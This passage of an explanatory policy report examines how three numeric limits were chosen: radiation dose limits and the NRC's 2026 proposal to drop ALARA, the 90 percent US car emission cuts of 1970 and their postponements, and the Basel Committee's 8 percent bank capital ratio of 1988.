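Among the bomb survivors, cancer deaths rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 milligrays (for this purpose, about 100 millisieverts). Below that, chance and small biases make the pattern hard to see. The survivors also received their dose almost at once, whereas nuclear workers receive theirs over a career. Studies of workers are therefore better evidence about the doses that limits govern.

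One of the largest such studies is INWORKS, which follows nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. In 2023 Richardson and colleagues reported on 309,932 of them. The rate of death from solid cancer rose by 52 percent per gray, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 27 to 77 percent. Among workers whose total dose was below 100 milligrays, the increase per gray was about twice as large, though less certain. These results do not support the idea that risk vanishes at low doses. They also cast doubt on the ICRP's decision to assume that people exposed slowly face half the risk per unit of dose that bomb survivors did.

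Critics reply that the effect is small enough for something else to explain it. A slope of 52 percent per gray means that a worker with a dose of 20 milligrays has a cancer death rate about 1 percent higher than normal. If workers with higher doses also smoked slightly more, or were exposed to more asbestos, that alone could produce the difference. The researchers had no smoking histories for most of the workers, so they checked indirectly by leaving out cancers of the lung and its lining, which smoking and asbestos often cause. The slope changed only modestly, so smoking is unlikely to explain the whole result. Errors in early dose records are harder to rule out, although the slope was steeper among workers hired more recently, whose records are better.

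The other main objection is biological. In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine argued that cells repair damage more effectively at low doses, so a straight line exaggerates the risk there. Both sides accept that cells repair DNA, but they disagree over whether the repair is perfect. In a 2012 paper that the NRC still quotes, its staff argued that a dose could be harmless only if repair were totally effective, and that the body's later defences against tumours are efficient but "can be bypassed". Imperfect repair would make the line less steep at low doses, but it would not make any dose safe.

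In 2018 the NCRP reviewed 29 sets of epidemiological studies and found that most gave the linear model at least some support. It concluded that no alternative was more practical or prudent for radiation protection. That is a fair reading of the evidence for doses above a few tens of millisieverts. At 1 millisievert the model remains an assumption, and no feasible study of cancer rates could test it.

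Overestimating the risk of radiation can also do harm. The ICRP warned in 1977 that it could lead people to choose alternatives more dangerous than the radiation. For example, someone might refuse a useful scan, or a country might burn coal because it has made nuclear power too expensive.

### The US changes of 2025 and 2026

This last worry became government policy on 23 May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reform of the NRC. The order set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. According to the American Institute of Physics, it criticised the linear no-threshold model as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The NRC was to reconsider both the model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits", under which doses below a fixed level would need no further reduction.

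The Department of Energy acted first, removing ALARA from its regulations. According to the AIP, those regulations cover the department's reactors and those that contractors run for it outside the national laboratories, including its pilot programme for new designs. The NRC regulates commercial reactors, hospitals and other users of radioactive material, so its decision affects far more people. On 1 July 2026 it announced a proposal that the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called potentially the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991.

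The NRC concluded that no agreed alternative to the linear model was ready for use in regulation, and that the evidence did not support a fixed dose below which radiation poses no cancer risk. It cited a 2020 analysis suggesting that if such a threshold exists, it is no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of the yearly limit for workers. The order seemed to expect the opposite findings, and the agency was under political pressure to reach them, so its conclusions carry some weight.

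The NRC therefore proposed to keep the limits of 50 millisieverts for workers and 1 for the public, and to remove ALARA. The agency thought "reasonably" had lost its meaning in practice. Employers felt they had to adopt any available way of reducing a dose, however small the benefit, and inspectors could enforce the duty inconsistently. Under the proposed "graded approach", certain doses below the limit would instead trigger specific precautions, such as extra shielding or more careful planning of the work. In this report's terms, the NRC would replace an open-ended duty with a set of thresholds. The precautions would also have a narrower purpose than ALARA, because they are meant to keep workers from exceeding the limit.

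The NRC's proposed rule would keep its numeric radiation dose limits but loosen how the agency applies them. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying, "Our radiation dose limits remain unchanged." Under the proposal, workers could exceed some yearly limits if their employers took certain steps and kept them within a multi-year limit. After an accidental overexposure, an assessment of the dose over five years would replace the current reporting criteria. Companies could also apply for higher limits for members of the public, case by case.

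Critics focused on exposures below the limits. Pappas (2026) reported in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. The NRC answered that the limits are well below levels associated with health effects, McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. For workers, this is hard to reconcile with the agency's own finding that any safe level would be at most 10 millisieverts. A worker who received 50 millisieverts a year would pass 100 in just over two years, and bomb survivors show a clear rise in cancer above that dose.

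Doses may not rise much in practice. Employers could keep their existing programmes, and Nieh expected little change at large reactors already in operation. But if practice changes little, the benefits will be limited too. The NRC estimated that industry would save about $9.5 million a year, a small sum across all its licensees, although the agency said it could not quantify every benefit. The nuclear engineer Katy Huff argued, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026), that weaker rules without new evidence would not speed up nuclear construction. Supporters hope for more from new, smaller reactors, whose designers could plan around fixed numbers from the start.

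The case for keeping 50 millisieverts is weaker without ALARA. The ICRP in 1977 and the NRC in 1991 both defended that limit by pointing out that actual doses were much lower, but doses were lower partly because of the duty to reduce them. Public comments on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

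## The 90 percent cut in US car emissions, from 1970 to the present

The experts who set radiation limits mostly chose numbers that employers could meet without great expense. In 1970, by contrast, the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make car manufacturers cut three pollutants by 90 percent within about five years, although nobody yet knew how to mass-produce a car that clean.

The law covered carbon monoxide, which reduces the oxygen that blood can carry, and hydrocarbons, which are mostly unburned fuel. Cars of model year 1975 had to emit at least 90 percent less of each than the government allowed for 1970 models. The law also covered nitrogen oxides, which react with hydrocarbons in sunlight to form smog. Cars of model year 1976 had to emit at least 90 percent less of these than 1971 cars did on average, according to an EPA report reproduced in a U.S. Supreme Court filing. The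 EPA gives the resulting limits as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. A car had to stay within them for 50,000 miles.

### The rollback calculation

The figure of 90 percent goes back to a 1970 paper by Delbert Barth, an official at the federal air pollution agency that the EPA absorbed later that year. Barth started from how clean city air should be and worked back to how much cars could emit, so his method was a calibration. His formula, known as proportional rollback, is

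R = (g × P − D) ÷ (g × P − B)

Here R is the required cut in emissions, P is the worst measured pollution, D is the desired level, B is the natural background level and g is the expected growth in traffic. The product g × P is the level the worst pollution would reach if traffic grew as expected and cars got no cleaner.

Carbon monoxide is a simple example. The numbers below are round ones chosen for illustration, except for the desired level of 9 ppm, which matches the later US air quality standard.

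1. The worst city has 40 ppm, and officials expect traffic to double, so the air would reach 80 ppm.
2. To get down to 9 ppm, the city must lose 71 ppm.
3. The background level is 1 ppm, so emissions would account for 79 of the 80 ppm.
4. The required cut is 71 ÷ 79, or 90 percent.

Federal officials had treated cuts of this size as goals for 1980. General Motors testified in 1972 that the new law had in effect moved those goals up to 1975, according to a document published by Michigan in the World, a University of Michigan history project. So the air-quality calculation roughly explains the size of the cut, but not the date. The calculation also gives a different result for each pollutant, so Congress was probably rounding when it applied 90 percent to all three.

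### How weak the inputs were

Small changes to the inputs can greatly change the emissions allowed, even when the required percentage cut changes little. If the worst reading in the example were 25 ppm, the required cut would be 84 percent instead of 90, which would let each car emit about 60 percent more.

The formula also assumes that pollution above the background level falls in proportion to emissions. This is reasonable for carbon monoxide, which comes straight from the exhaust pipe, but much less so for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, which forms in the air from other pollutants. Finklea (1974), who ran an EPA research centre, warned in *Auto Emissions and Public Health* that a change in the mix of those pollutants could reduce smog in a city centre while leaving it unchanged or worse downwind. Finklea also thought the health evidence had major gaps for every regulated pollutant.

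Congress also measured its cut from 1970 models, which were already cleaner than the cars without emission controls that produced most of the dirty air of the 1960s. Edward Cole, the president of General Motors, complained about this in a letter printed in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970). He calculated that the real cut from 1960 levels was 98 percent for hydrocarbons and 97.5 percent for carbon monoxide. By the EPA's later figures for uncontrolled cars, 8.7 grams of hydrocarbons and 87 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, the cuts were about 95 and 96 percent. The choice of baseline still made a large difference, since a 90 percent cut from an uncontrolled car would have allowed 8.7 grams of carbon monoxide per mile instead of the 3.4 that the law allowed.

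The worst problem was with nitrogen dioxide, the nitrogen oxide that regulators limit in outdoor air. The federal monitoring network and several key health studies measured it by bubbling air through a liquid for 24 hours and testing the liquid. Laboratories assumed the liquid always caught 35 percent of the gas. When the EPA obtained equipment that could produce known concentrations, it found that the liquid caught much more than 35 percent in clean air and much less in dirty air. If the liquid caught 70 percent, for example, the laboratory would report twice the true concentration. Another gas in car exhaust, nitric oxide, also pushed the readings up. The EPA withdrew the method.

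The discovery weakened the case for the nitrogen oxide limit but didn't show what the limit should have been. According to Finklea, the method read too high below about 120 micrograms per cubic metre and too low above that. The air quality standard was 100. The most important health studies were also flawed because they compared neighbourhoods in Chattanooga near an army plant that also emitted acid droplets. Finklea still judged the air quality standard adequate, but William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, told senators in 1973 that he doubted both the measurements and the car limit based on them.

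Heywood, Jacoby and colleagues (1977) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were harsher about all the limits. They wrote in *Regulating the Automobile* that the limits came from a model with "almost no empirical basis whatever", and found that the country was collecting too little data to tell whether the limits were too strict or too lenient. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, the law's main author, maintained that Congress had used the best evidence it had. But in June 1973, two and a half years after the law passed, he and his colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences whether existing data supported the health standards.

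### Why Congress put the number in the law

Regulators set a technology-forcing limit beyond what existing technology can meet, to make companies invent something better. Congress chose this approach because its earlier one had worked badly. Under a 1965 law, federal officials could demand only what was technologically feasible, and the carmakers knew most about what that was. The secretary responsible for the programme testified in 1967 that the technology had "tended to meander along" until regulation pushed it forward. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers for conspiring to delay pollution controls.

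In 1970 the head of the federal air pollution agency asked Muskie's subcommittee to allow "a reasonable time" for compliance, because some of the necessary devices did not exist. Senator Thomas Eagleton answered that he was trying to "force the state of the art", according to a newspaper article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1970). Senator John Sherman Cooper thought companies would not make their greatest effort without a fixed limit. He also pointed out that cars lasted about ten years, so each year of delay would put millions more dirty cars on the road for a decade. He admitted that nobody knew whether the industry could meet the deadline.

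Cole wanted Congress to let the executive branch decide how clean the air had to be and whether carmakers could mass-produce the technology. He said some experimental cars had very low emissions, but building millions of them to last was a different problem, like mass-producing moon rockets. His description of the engineering was fair, but he was asking Congress to return to the earlier arrangement, which had produced little.

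Congress chose the number itself, which allowed it to be much stricter than a government agency could have been. An agency would have had to defend its reasoning in court, and Heywood and colleagues concluded that no agency could have justified limits this strict under general instructions. Public anger about dirty air also made opposition risky. The Senate passed its bill 73 to 0, and Time (1970) reported that one senator congratulated Muskie on having "gotten motherhood through".

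The EPA could, however, suspend the limits for one year if a suspension was essential to the public interest or public health, the companies had made good-faith efforts, and effective technology was not available. The National Academy of Sciences was to study whether the limits could be met as the deadline approached. If all else failed, Cooper said, the industry could come back to Congress.

### The court case and the postponements

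Five manufacturers asked for the one-year suspension in spring 1972, and Ruckelshaus refused. He had data on about 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the 1975 limits for both hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and none had driven 50,000 miles with a complete control system. Ruckelshaus adjusted the companies' results for factors including the lead content of fuel, wear on the catalyst and differences between prototypes and production cars. He concluded that the companies had not proved the technology unavailable.

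Four manufacturers appealed the EPA's refusal to suspend the standards for a year. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the agency could rely on predictions of technical progress, not just on the technology that existed in 1972, but it would not accept a "crystal ball" inquiry. It sent the decision back because the EPA had not shown that its predictions were reliable. The court thought wrongly refusing a suspension would be worse than wrongly granting one, so the EPA needed strong evidence to refuse. A wrong refusal might leave manufacturers unable to sell enough cars, with serious effects on jobs, while a wrong grant would make the air somewhat dirtier for a year.

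On 11 April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the suspension and set temporary limits in a ruling printed in the U.S. Senate's hearing record (1973). Outside California, 1975 cars could emit 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, which he thought most models could meet without a catalytic converter. In California the limits were 0.9 and 9 grams, strict enough to require one. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so the companies would learn to make converters in quantity before they needed them nationwide.

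The EPA postponed the nitrogen oxide limit by a year that July. An Arab oil embargo began in October, and the debate turned to fuel. In December senators voted 67 to 19 against delaying the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits until 1978, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clean Air Standards Extension* (1973). A 1974 energy law nevertheless moved those limits to 1977, and in 1975 the EPA moved them to 1978 because it feared that converters would produce sulphuric acid mist. President Ford asked for a further freeze until 1981 in exchange for better fuel economy. The White House argued in a paper held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1975) that stricter limits would make little difference to air quality before 1985.

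By July 1977 manufacturers were preparing to build 1978 models they could not legally sell. In August Congress amended the Clean Air Act. It kept the original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but postponed them. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0, starting in 1981, so the required cut in nitrogen oxides was about 75 percent instead of 90.

The table shows the federal limits in grams per mile. Bold figures mark the first model year when the original limit or a stricter one applied.

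| Model years | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls (typical emissions) | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1970 law, for 1975 and 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975–76 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1977–79 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | **0.41** | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | **3.4** | 1.0 |
| 1994 | 0.25 | 3.4 | **0.4** |

The original limits therefore took effect five years late for hydrocarbons, six years late for carbon monoxide and eighteen years late for nitrogen oxides. The EPA let some models exceed the carbon monoxide limit for another two years, and manufacturers phased in the 1994 limits over several model years. The EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994) lists the 0.4 gram limit for nitrogen oxides as current by August 1994.

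People on both sides misjudged the progress. In the 1977 debate, a senator defending the carmakers said they had cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 83 percent since 1970, but that figure is correct only relative to uncontrolled cars. The limits in force in 1977 were about 63 percent lower for hydrocarbons and 56 percent lower for carbon monoxide than what the government allowed in 1970. That same year, Heywood and colleagues doubted that cars would ever meet the limits set by the 1970 law, which proved too pessimistic.

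### What the catalytic converter changed

A catalytic converter treats exhaust after it leaves the engine. The converters on most 1975 cars used platinum and palladium to make hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen, which turned them into water and carbon dioxide. Nitrogen oxides need the opposite reaction, which removes oxygen from them. This chemical difference was one reason the nitrogen oxide limit took longer, separate from the dispute over health data.

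Engineers first planned to use two catalysts in a row, one for exhaust with little oxygen and one for exhaust with added air. Around 1981, most carmakers instead adopted a single "three-way" catalyst, which handles all three pollutants but works well only when the engine burns almost exactly the right mixture of air and fuel. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust and an electronic controller kept the mixture within that narrow range.

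Lead coats a catalyst and ruins it, so the converter also required unleaded petrol. US lead emissions fell by 96 percent between the 1960s and the 1990s, mainly because of the move away from leaded petrol (Harris, 2023, *Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*). This was a major benefit to children's health, although the calculation behind the 90 percent cut did not include lead.

The National Academy of Sciences (1973) worried that the short deadline would commit the industry to fragile catalysts when a better engine might be available. Honda had built a small engine that met the 1975 limits without a catalyst, and the Academy expected it to be cheaper and use less fuel. The concern was reasonable, since a company with two years to comply will choose whatever it can finish in time. But catalysts became durable enough, and Honda later adopted them too.

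### Forecasts and outcomes

In 1970 General Motors said that meeting the limits by 1975 was "not technologically possible". In 1973 the manufacturers predicted repeated production stoppages in the first year of catalysts, and Chrysler and others expected many converters to fail on the road. But in June of that year Robert Fri, the acting head of the EPA, wrote to senators that it was "now clear" that the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits were technically feasible. Muskie quoted the letter in the Congressional Record's *The 1970 Clean Air Act* (1973). Manufacturers put catalysts on most new 1975 cars, and the stoppages did not happen. This does not quite refute the forecast, because Ruckelshaus had introduced catalysts gradually to avoid stoppages.

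The National Academy of Sciences estimated that a car meeting the 1975 limits would cost its owner about $225 a year more than a 1970 car during its first five years. The estimate was $270 for the 1976 limits and already $100 for an ordinary 1973 car. Most of the cost of the catalyst systems came from the extra fuel that the Academy expected them to use. Equipping all 100 million cars in the country with such a system would cost about $23.5 billion a year.

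The predicted fuel penalty turned out to be largely wrong. Earlier controls had reduced pollution by making the engine run less efficiently. Once a converter cleaned the exhaust, engineers could retune the engine, and 1975 models generally used less fuel than 1974 models. By 1981, cars met the original hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits and went much further on a gallon than they had in 1974. The converter explains only part of this improvement, because cars had also become smaller and a separate 1975 law had set fuel economy standards. The 1981 results also aren't a direct test of the Academy's estimate, which was for the cost of meeting the full limits by 1975, because manufacturers had several more years to bring costs down.

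It is less clear whether the industry could have met the original dates. Some 1977 cars sold in California met the stricter hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits that a Senate bill proposed for 1979, according to a fact sheet in the Congressional Record. This suggests that carmakers chose at least part of the delay. They knew that Congress would not shut down the country's largest industry, so they could expect an extension if they all missed a deadline together. But a few compliant models do not prove that every factory could have switched in time, and the Academy had doubted this for the 1976 limits.

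The evidence for the policy as a whole is stronger. In the decade after 1970, emissions fell far more than manufacturers had said was possible, even though the manufacturers missed every original deadline. The air improved less than the test results suggest, because the official tests used a small number of carefully prepared cars, driven by professionals on a cycle based on Los Angeles traffic. On ordinary cars, the emission controls wore out or were poorly maintained. Some manufacturers later cheated by exploiting the difference between test and road conditions.

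### Tightening since 1994 and the changes of 2025 and 2026

US limits on car pollutants are now far below those in the 1970 law. Tier 2 limits, which began in 2004, brought average nitrogen oxide emissions down to 0.07 grams per mile. Tier 3, adopted in 2014, limited nitrogen oxides and organic gases (roughly the old hydrocarbons) to a combined average of 0.03 grams per mile by 2025. The 1970 law allowed 0.81 grams for the two together, so the newer limit is about 96 percent lower. A 2024 rule was to halve that limit by 2032. These limits apply to the average across the cars a manufacturer sells, so a company can sell a dirtier model if it sells enough cleaner ones.

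Greenhouse-gas limits have a separate and much shorter history. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. In 2009 the EPA formally concluded, in its "endangerment finding", that these gases threaten public health and welfare. Its limits for cars began with model year 2012. The 2024 rule set an average of 85 grams of carbon dioxide per mile for 2032, which manufacturers could reach most easily by selling many electric cars.

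In February 2026 the Trump administration's EPA withdrew the endangerment finding and repealed all its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate cars because of climate change. States and environmental groups challenged the decision in court. The repeal did not change the limits on hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides or soot.

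The two kinds of limit still affect each other, because electric cars count as zero in a manufacturer's pollutant average. If companies sell fewer of them, their petrol cars will have to be cleaner to meet the same average, which gives the companies a new reason to ask for looser pollutant limits. California is also less able to act before the rest of the country, as it did with the catalytic converter. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling the federal permission for several of the state's vehicle rules, including one that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. California sued the same day.

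## The 8 percent bank capital ratio of 1988

No government could impose a capital limit on the world's banks the way Congress could impose emission limits on cars sold in the United States, so supervisors from twelve countries had to agree on one. In July 1988 they agreed that, by the end of 1992, banks operating internationally would need capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets.

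The supervisors met as the Basel Committee. Central bank governors from the main industrial countries had set it up at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and left banks abroad with heavy losses. The Committee cannot make law, so each member country had to write the agreement into its own rules.

### What the ratio demands

A bank's assets are what it owns or is owed, mostly loans and bonds. Its liabilities are what it owes, mostly deposits. In its simplest form, capital is the difference between the two, and it belongs to the shareholders. The bank lends it out along with the deposits rather than keeping it as cash in a vault. When an asset loses value, capital shrinks first, which protects depositors, as Esho, Farag and Reynolds explain in *Bank regulation and supervision* (2025).

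Suppose a bank has $100 million of company loans, $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital. If borrowers default on $5 million, the capital falls to $3 million and the bank can still repay every depositor. If they default on $10 million, the bank owes $2 million more than it owns. Depositors who suspect this have reason to withdraw their money before others do.

To calculate risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage meant to reflect its riskiness. The 1988 accord used five weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent. The table applies them to a bank with $100 million of assets.

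| What the bank holds | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government bonds | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $50 million | $4 million |
| Company loans | 100% | $100 million | $8 million |
| $30 million of bonds, $40 million of mortgages and $30 million of company loans | Mixed | $50 million | $4 million |

Under a plain ratio of capital to total assets, a bank must hold as much capital against a government bond as against a loan to a struggling company, which gives it a reason to sell its bonds. Risk weights remove that incentive. The accord also applied them to promises that do not appear on a balance sheet, such as loan guarantees.

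But the weights make the 8 percent ratio hard to compare with other limits. From 1985, American regulators required total capital of 6 percent of all assets (Tufts and Moloney, 2022, *The History of Supervisory Expectations for Capital Adequacy*). The mixed bank in the table would need $6 million under that rule and only $4 million under the accord, although 8 percent sounds stricter. The two rules also defined capital differently, and American regulators kept an unweighted ratio alongside the new one.

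### From the debt crisis to an agreement

American banks' equity fell from about 8 percent of their assets in 1960 to below 6 percent in 1975, according to *Basel III A* (McNamara, Piontek and Metrick, 2014). Supervisors abroad measured capital in different ways, so they could not easily compare their own banks with American ones. In 1975, continental European countries tended to require risk-weighted ratios, while Britain and the United States had no formal ratio, according to *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988* (Goodhart, 2011).

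In 1982 a debt crisis in Latin America raised doubts about whether the large banks that had lent there were solvent. In 1983 Congress debated the US government's request to contribute more to the International Monetary Fund. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024) reports that Congress used the debate to demand a review of capital requirements for large American banks. Congress feared that stricter rules would put these banks at a disadvantage to foreign ones, so it also asked regulators to seek similar rules abroad.

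American regulators also had a legal reason to want a number. They had been judging each bank's capital case by case, and in 1983 an appeals court rejected one of those judgments. Later that year Congress explicitly authorized them to set minimum levels, which they did in 1985.

In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, proposed a minimum capital ratio of 5 percent of total assets to the other central bank governors. They rejected it but gave the Basel Committee a mandate to work on bringing capital rules closer together. Archival research in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (Drach, 2018) found that the governors also let the committee's chairman, Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, make recommendations that not every member supported. Japan, France and Germany opposed the effort to align capital rules.

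The United States and Britain then negotiated confidentially outside the Committee. In January 1987 they announced that they had agreed on a common definition of capital and a system of risk weights, and Japan joined them later that year. The remaining countries faced what Amrein calls a fait accompli. New York and London were leading financial centres, so other countries' banks would probably have to meet the new rules there even if their governments signed nothing. The Committee used the three countries' agreement as its starting point and reached its own in December 1987.

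The European Community had been working on bank capital since the 1970s, and one of its committees had already devised risk weights of 0, 20 and 100 percent. In 1989 the Community mostly copied the Basel accord into European law instead of building on that work. Several European officials had sat on both that committee and the Basel Committee and had carried ideas between them, which made the change smaller.

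### Where the 8 came from

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) set the ratio at 8 percent but contains no calculation that leads to that number. The accord mentions consultations and "preliminary testing", and states its aim as "soundly-based and consistent capital ratios", but it doesn't estimate how much a bank might lose or how often banks at the limit would fail.

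The most detailed history is Goodhart's, which, according to the Center for Financial Stability, draws on special access to the Committee's archives and interviews with participants. Amrein reports that Goodhart argues the 8 percent "emerged naturally", because the Committee's analyses showed that most banks already had ratios of around 7 to 10 percent. Similarly, Jackson, Perraudin and Saporta (2002) write in a Bank of England working paper, *Regulatory and 'economic' solvency standards for internationally active banks*, that 8 percent was the lowest level among banks that seemed to follow the industry's best practice.

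The choice was harder than the word "naturally" implies. Amrein also reports Drach's finding that the Committee considered a target of 10 percent in 1985 and 9 percent in 1987. According to the Committee's analyses, French and Japanese banks had too little capital for the ratios under discussion. British and American banks could meet them only by counting subordinated debt, which is money a bank has borrowed on the condition that it repays depositors first. Swiss banks would have had little trouble meeting the ratios.

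Negotiators probably took the range from existing ratios and settled on a number within it by bargaining. The fall from 10 to 8 percent looks like a series of concessions to countries with thinly capitalised banks, but the sequence alone does not prove this, because the definition of capital was also under negotiation. A 10 percent ratio under a generous definition can be easier to meet than an 8 percent ratio under a strict one.

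Jackson and colleagues later worked out how safe the limit made a bank. They simulated a bank that made only company loans to see how many of its borrowers would default or become less creditworthy within a year. They counted only the 4 percent that had to be shareholders' money, since subordinated debt absorbs losses only after a bank has failed. A bank at the minimum would survive the year with a probability between 99.0 and 99.9 percent, depending on the quality of its loans.

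That range is wide, since a bank has almost a 10 percent chance of failing within ten years at 99.0 percent and about a 1 percent chance at 99.9 percent. Jackson and colleagues also warned that their type of model may overestimate safety. They adapted a method that J.P. Morgan published in 1997, nine years after the accord, so their result describes the limit but does not explain how the Committee chose it. The ICRP similarly kept its limit of 50 millisieverts in 1977 and afterwards compared it with risks in other industries.

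The Committee could hardly have derived 8 percent from losses at failed banks, which would have implied a much higher number. Between 1980 and 1994, American bank failures cost the deposit insurer an average of about 27 percent of the failed banks' assets, according to figures that Jackson and colleagues cite. These losses are not a fair test of the 8 percent, because capital is meant mainly to prevent failures and selling a failed bank's assets in a hurry adds to the losses.

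### Bargaining over definitions

Even with a common ratio, each country could make it easier to meet by widening the definition of capital. The Committee divided capital into two tiers. Tier 1, the stricter category, consisted of shareholders' equity and published reserves, which every member country recognised as capital. It had to make up at least half of the total, so banks needed tier 1 capital of at least 4 percent of risk-weighted assets. For home mortgages, that meant $2 of tier 1 capital for every $100 lent.

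Tier 2 included much of what individual countries already counted as capital. The Committee accepted hidden reserves, which Swiss banks had been allowed to use since 1961. It also accepted several national mixtures of debt and equity, including *titres participatifs* in France, *Genussscheine* in Germany, perpetual debt in Britain and certain convertible debt in the United States. Subordinated debt could count for up to half the amount of tier 1. One country, which the Committee did not name, wanted to count only tier 1. Germany is a likely candidate because it had not accepted any subordinated debt as capital in 1975.

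The concession that mattered most to Japan let banks count 45 percent of their unrecorded gains on shares as tier 2 capital. Japanese banks held large amounts of stock in other companies, often bought long ago and still recorded at the original price. The Committee said the 55 percent discount reflected the risk that share prices would fall and the tax due on a sale, but it did not show how it had calculated the figure. It refused to let banks count unrecorded gains on their own buildings in the same way.

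A hypothetical example shows how much this could be worth. A bank has $1.8 billion of tier 1 capital, no other tier 2 capital, and shares it bought for $1 billion that are now worth $5 billion.

1. Without the shares, its capital supports $22.5 billion of company loans, since 8 percent of that is $1.8 billion.
2. The unrecorded gain is $4 billion, and 45 percent of it is another $1.8 billion.
3. With $3.6 billion of capital, the bank can make $45 billion of company loans.
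4. If the shares fall to $3 billion, only $0.9 billion of the gain counts, and the maximum drops to $33.75 billion.

The concession therefore made a bank's lending capacity depend on the stock market, and Japanese share prices fell by more than half between the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992.

Countries also bargained over the risk weights. The Committee gave home mortgages a weight of 50 percent because losses on them had been very low in most countries, but it published no loss figures to justify 50 rather than 30 or 70. The 1987 draft gave the lower weight only to loans to people who lived in the property. Banks in countries where most people rented would have gained little from this, so the Committee extended the lower weight to rented housing, according to the Basel Committee's *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*. The Committee did not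 accept an unnamed country's proposal to include other loans secured on property if they were worth no more than 60 percent of its value.

The Committee needed a list of safe countries for loans to governments and banks abroad. It chose the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and any country that had a special lending arrangement with the International Monetary Fund. The Committee described this kind of line as "clearly defined, albeit arbitrary". Turkey belonged to the OECD and Singapore did not, so a lender needed $1.60 of capital for a five-year loan of $100 to a Turkish bank and $8 for the same loan to a bank in Singapore. All loans to companies had the same weight, whether the borrower was large and profitable or close to bankruptcy.

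After the consultation, the Committee kept the 8 percent ratio and the basic definition of capital, and rejected changes that would have weakened the emphasis on high-quality capital or favoured some countries' banks. It also kept the already lenient timetable from the 1987 draft. Banks had no formal minimum until the end of 1990, when they had to reach 7.25 percent, and they could use looser definitions of capital until the end of 1992.

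### Safer banks or fairer competition

The Basel Committee said the accord was meant to strengthen the international banking system and to reduce what its *Proposals for International Convergence of capital measurement and standards* (1987) called "competitive inequality". Historians disagree more about which motive drove the negotiation than about whether both were present.

Capital can affect competition because shareholders usually expect a higher return than depositors. Suppose shareholders want 15 percent a year and depositors accept 8. A bank that funds a $100 million loan with 6 percent capital pays $8.42 million a year for the money. A bank with 3 percent capital pays $8.21 million, so it can charge the borrower about a fifth of a percentage point less and make the same profit. That could be enough to win a loan to a large company, where margins are thin. The gap is smaller if shareholders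 accept a lower return from a safer bank.

The evidence suggests that the Americans wanted the 1988 accord to raise their rivals' costs. Congress had asked for common rules because it worried about foreign competitors. Japanese banks had much lower capital ratios than American banks and most European ones, and they controlled about an eighth of American banking assets during a trade dispute between the two countries. The accord applied only to banks with significant international business, where competition between countries mattered most.

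There is equally concrete evidence that safety was a motive. Capital ratios had been falling before Japanese competition became a political issue, and the debt crisis had shown that large banks could suffer heavy losses at the same time. The United States had also imposed minimum ratios on its own banks in 1985 without waiting for Japan, which a government concerned only with competition would have had little reason to do. Accepting the concession on share gains would also have been strange if the main aim had been to handicap Japanese banks.

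The two motives also depended on each other. A country that raised capital requirements alone risked its banks losing business to foreign ones, so supervisors who wanted safer banks needed a common rule. Daniel Tarullo, later a Federal Reserve governor, called the motives "two interacting concerns", as quoted by McNamara and colleagues. Fear of bank failures best explains why supervisors wanted a limit, and competition best explains why it had to be international. Neither explains why the limit was 8 percent. A more fragile banking system would have justified a higher number, and banks could have competed equally at 6 or 12 percent.

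### Bank ratios and lending by 1992

In September 1993 the Basel Committee confirmed that member countries' banks with significant international business had met the minimum, according to its own history. By then, 99 percent of federally chartered US banks had tier 1 capital above 7.3 percent of risk-weighted assets, nearly twice the required 4 percent. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the accord.

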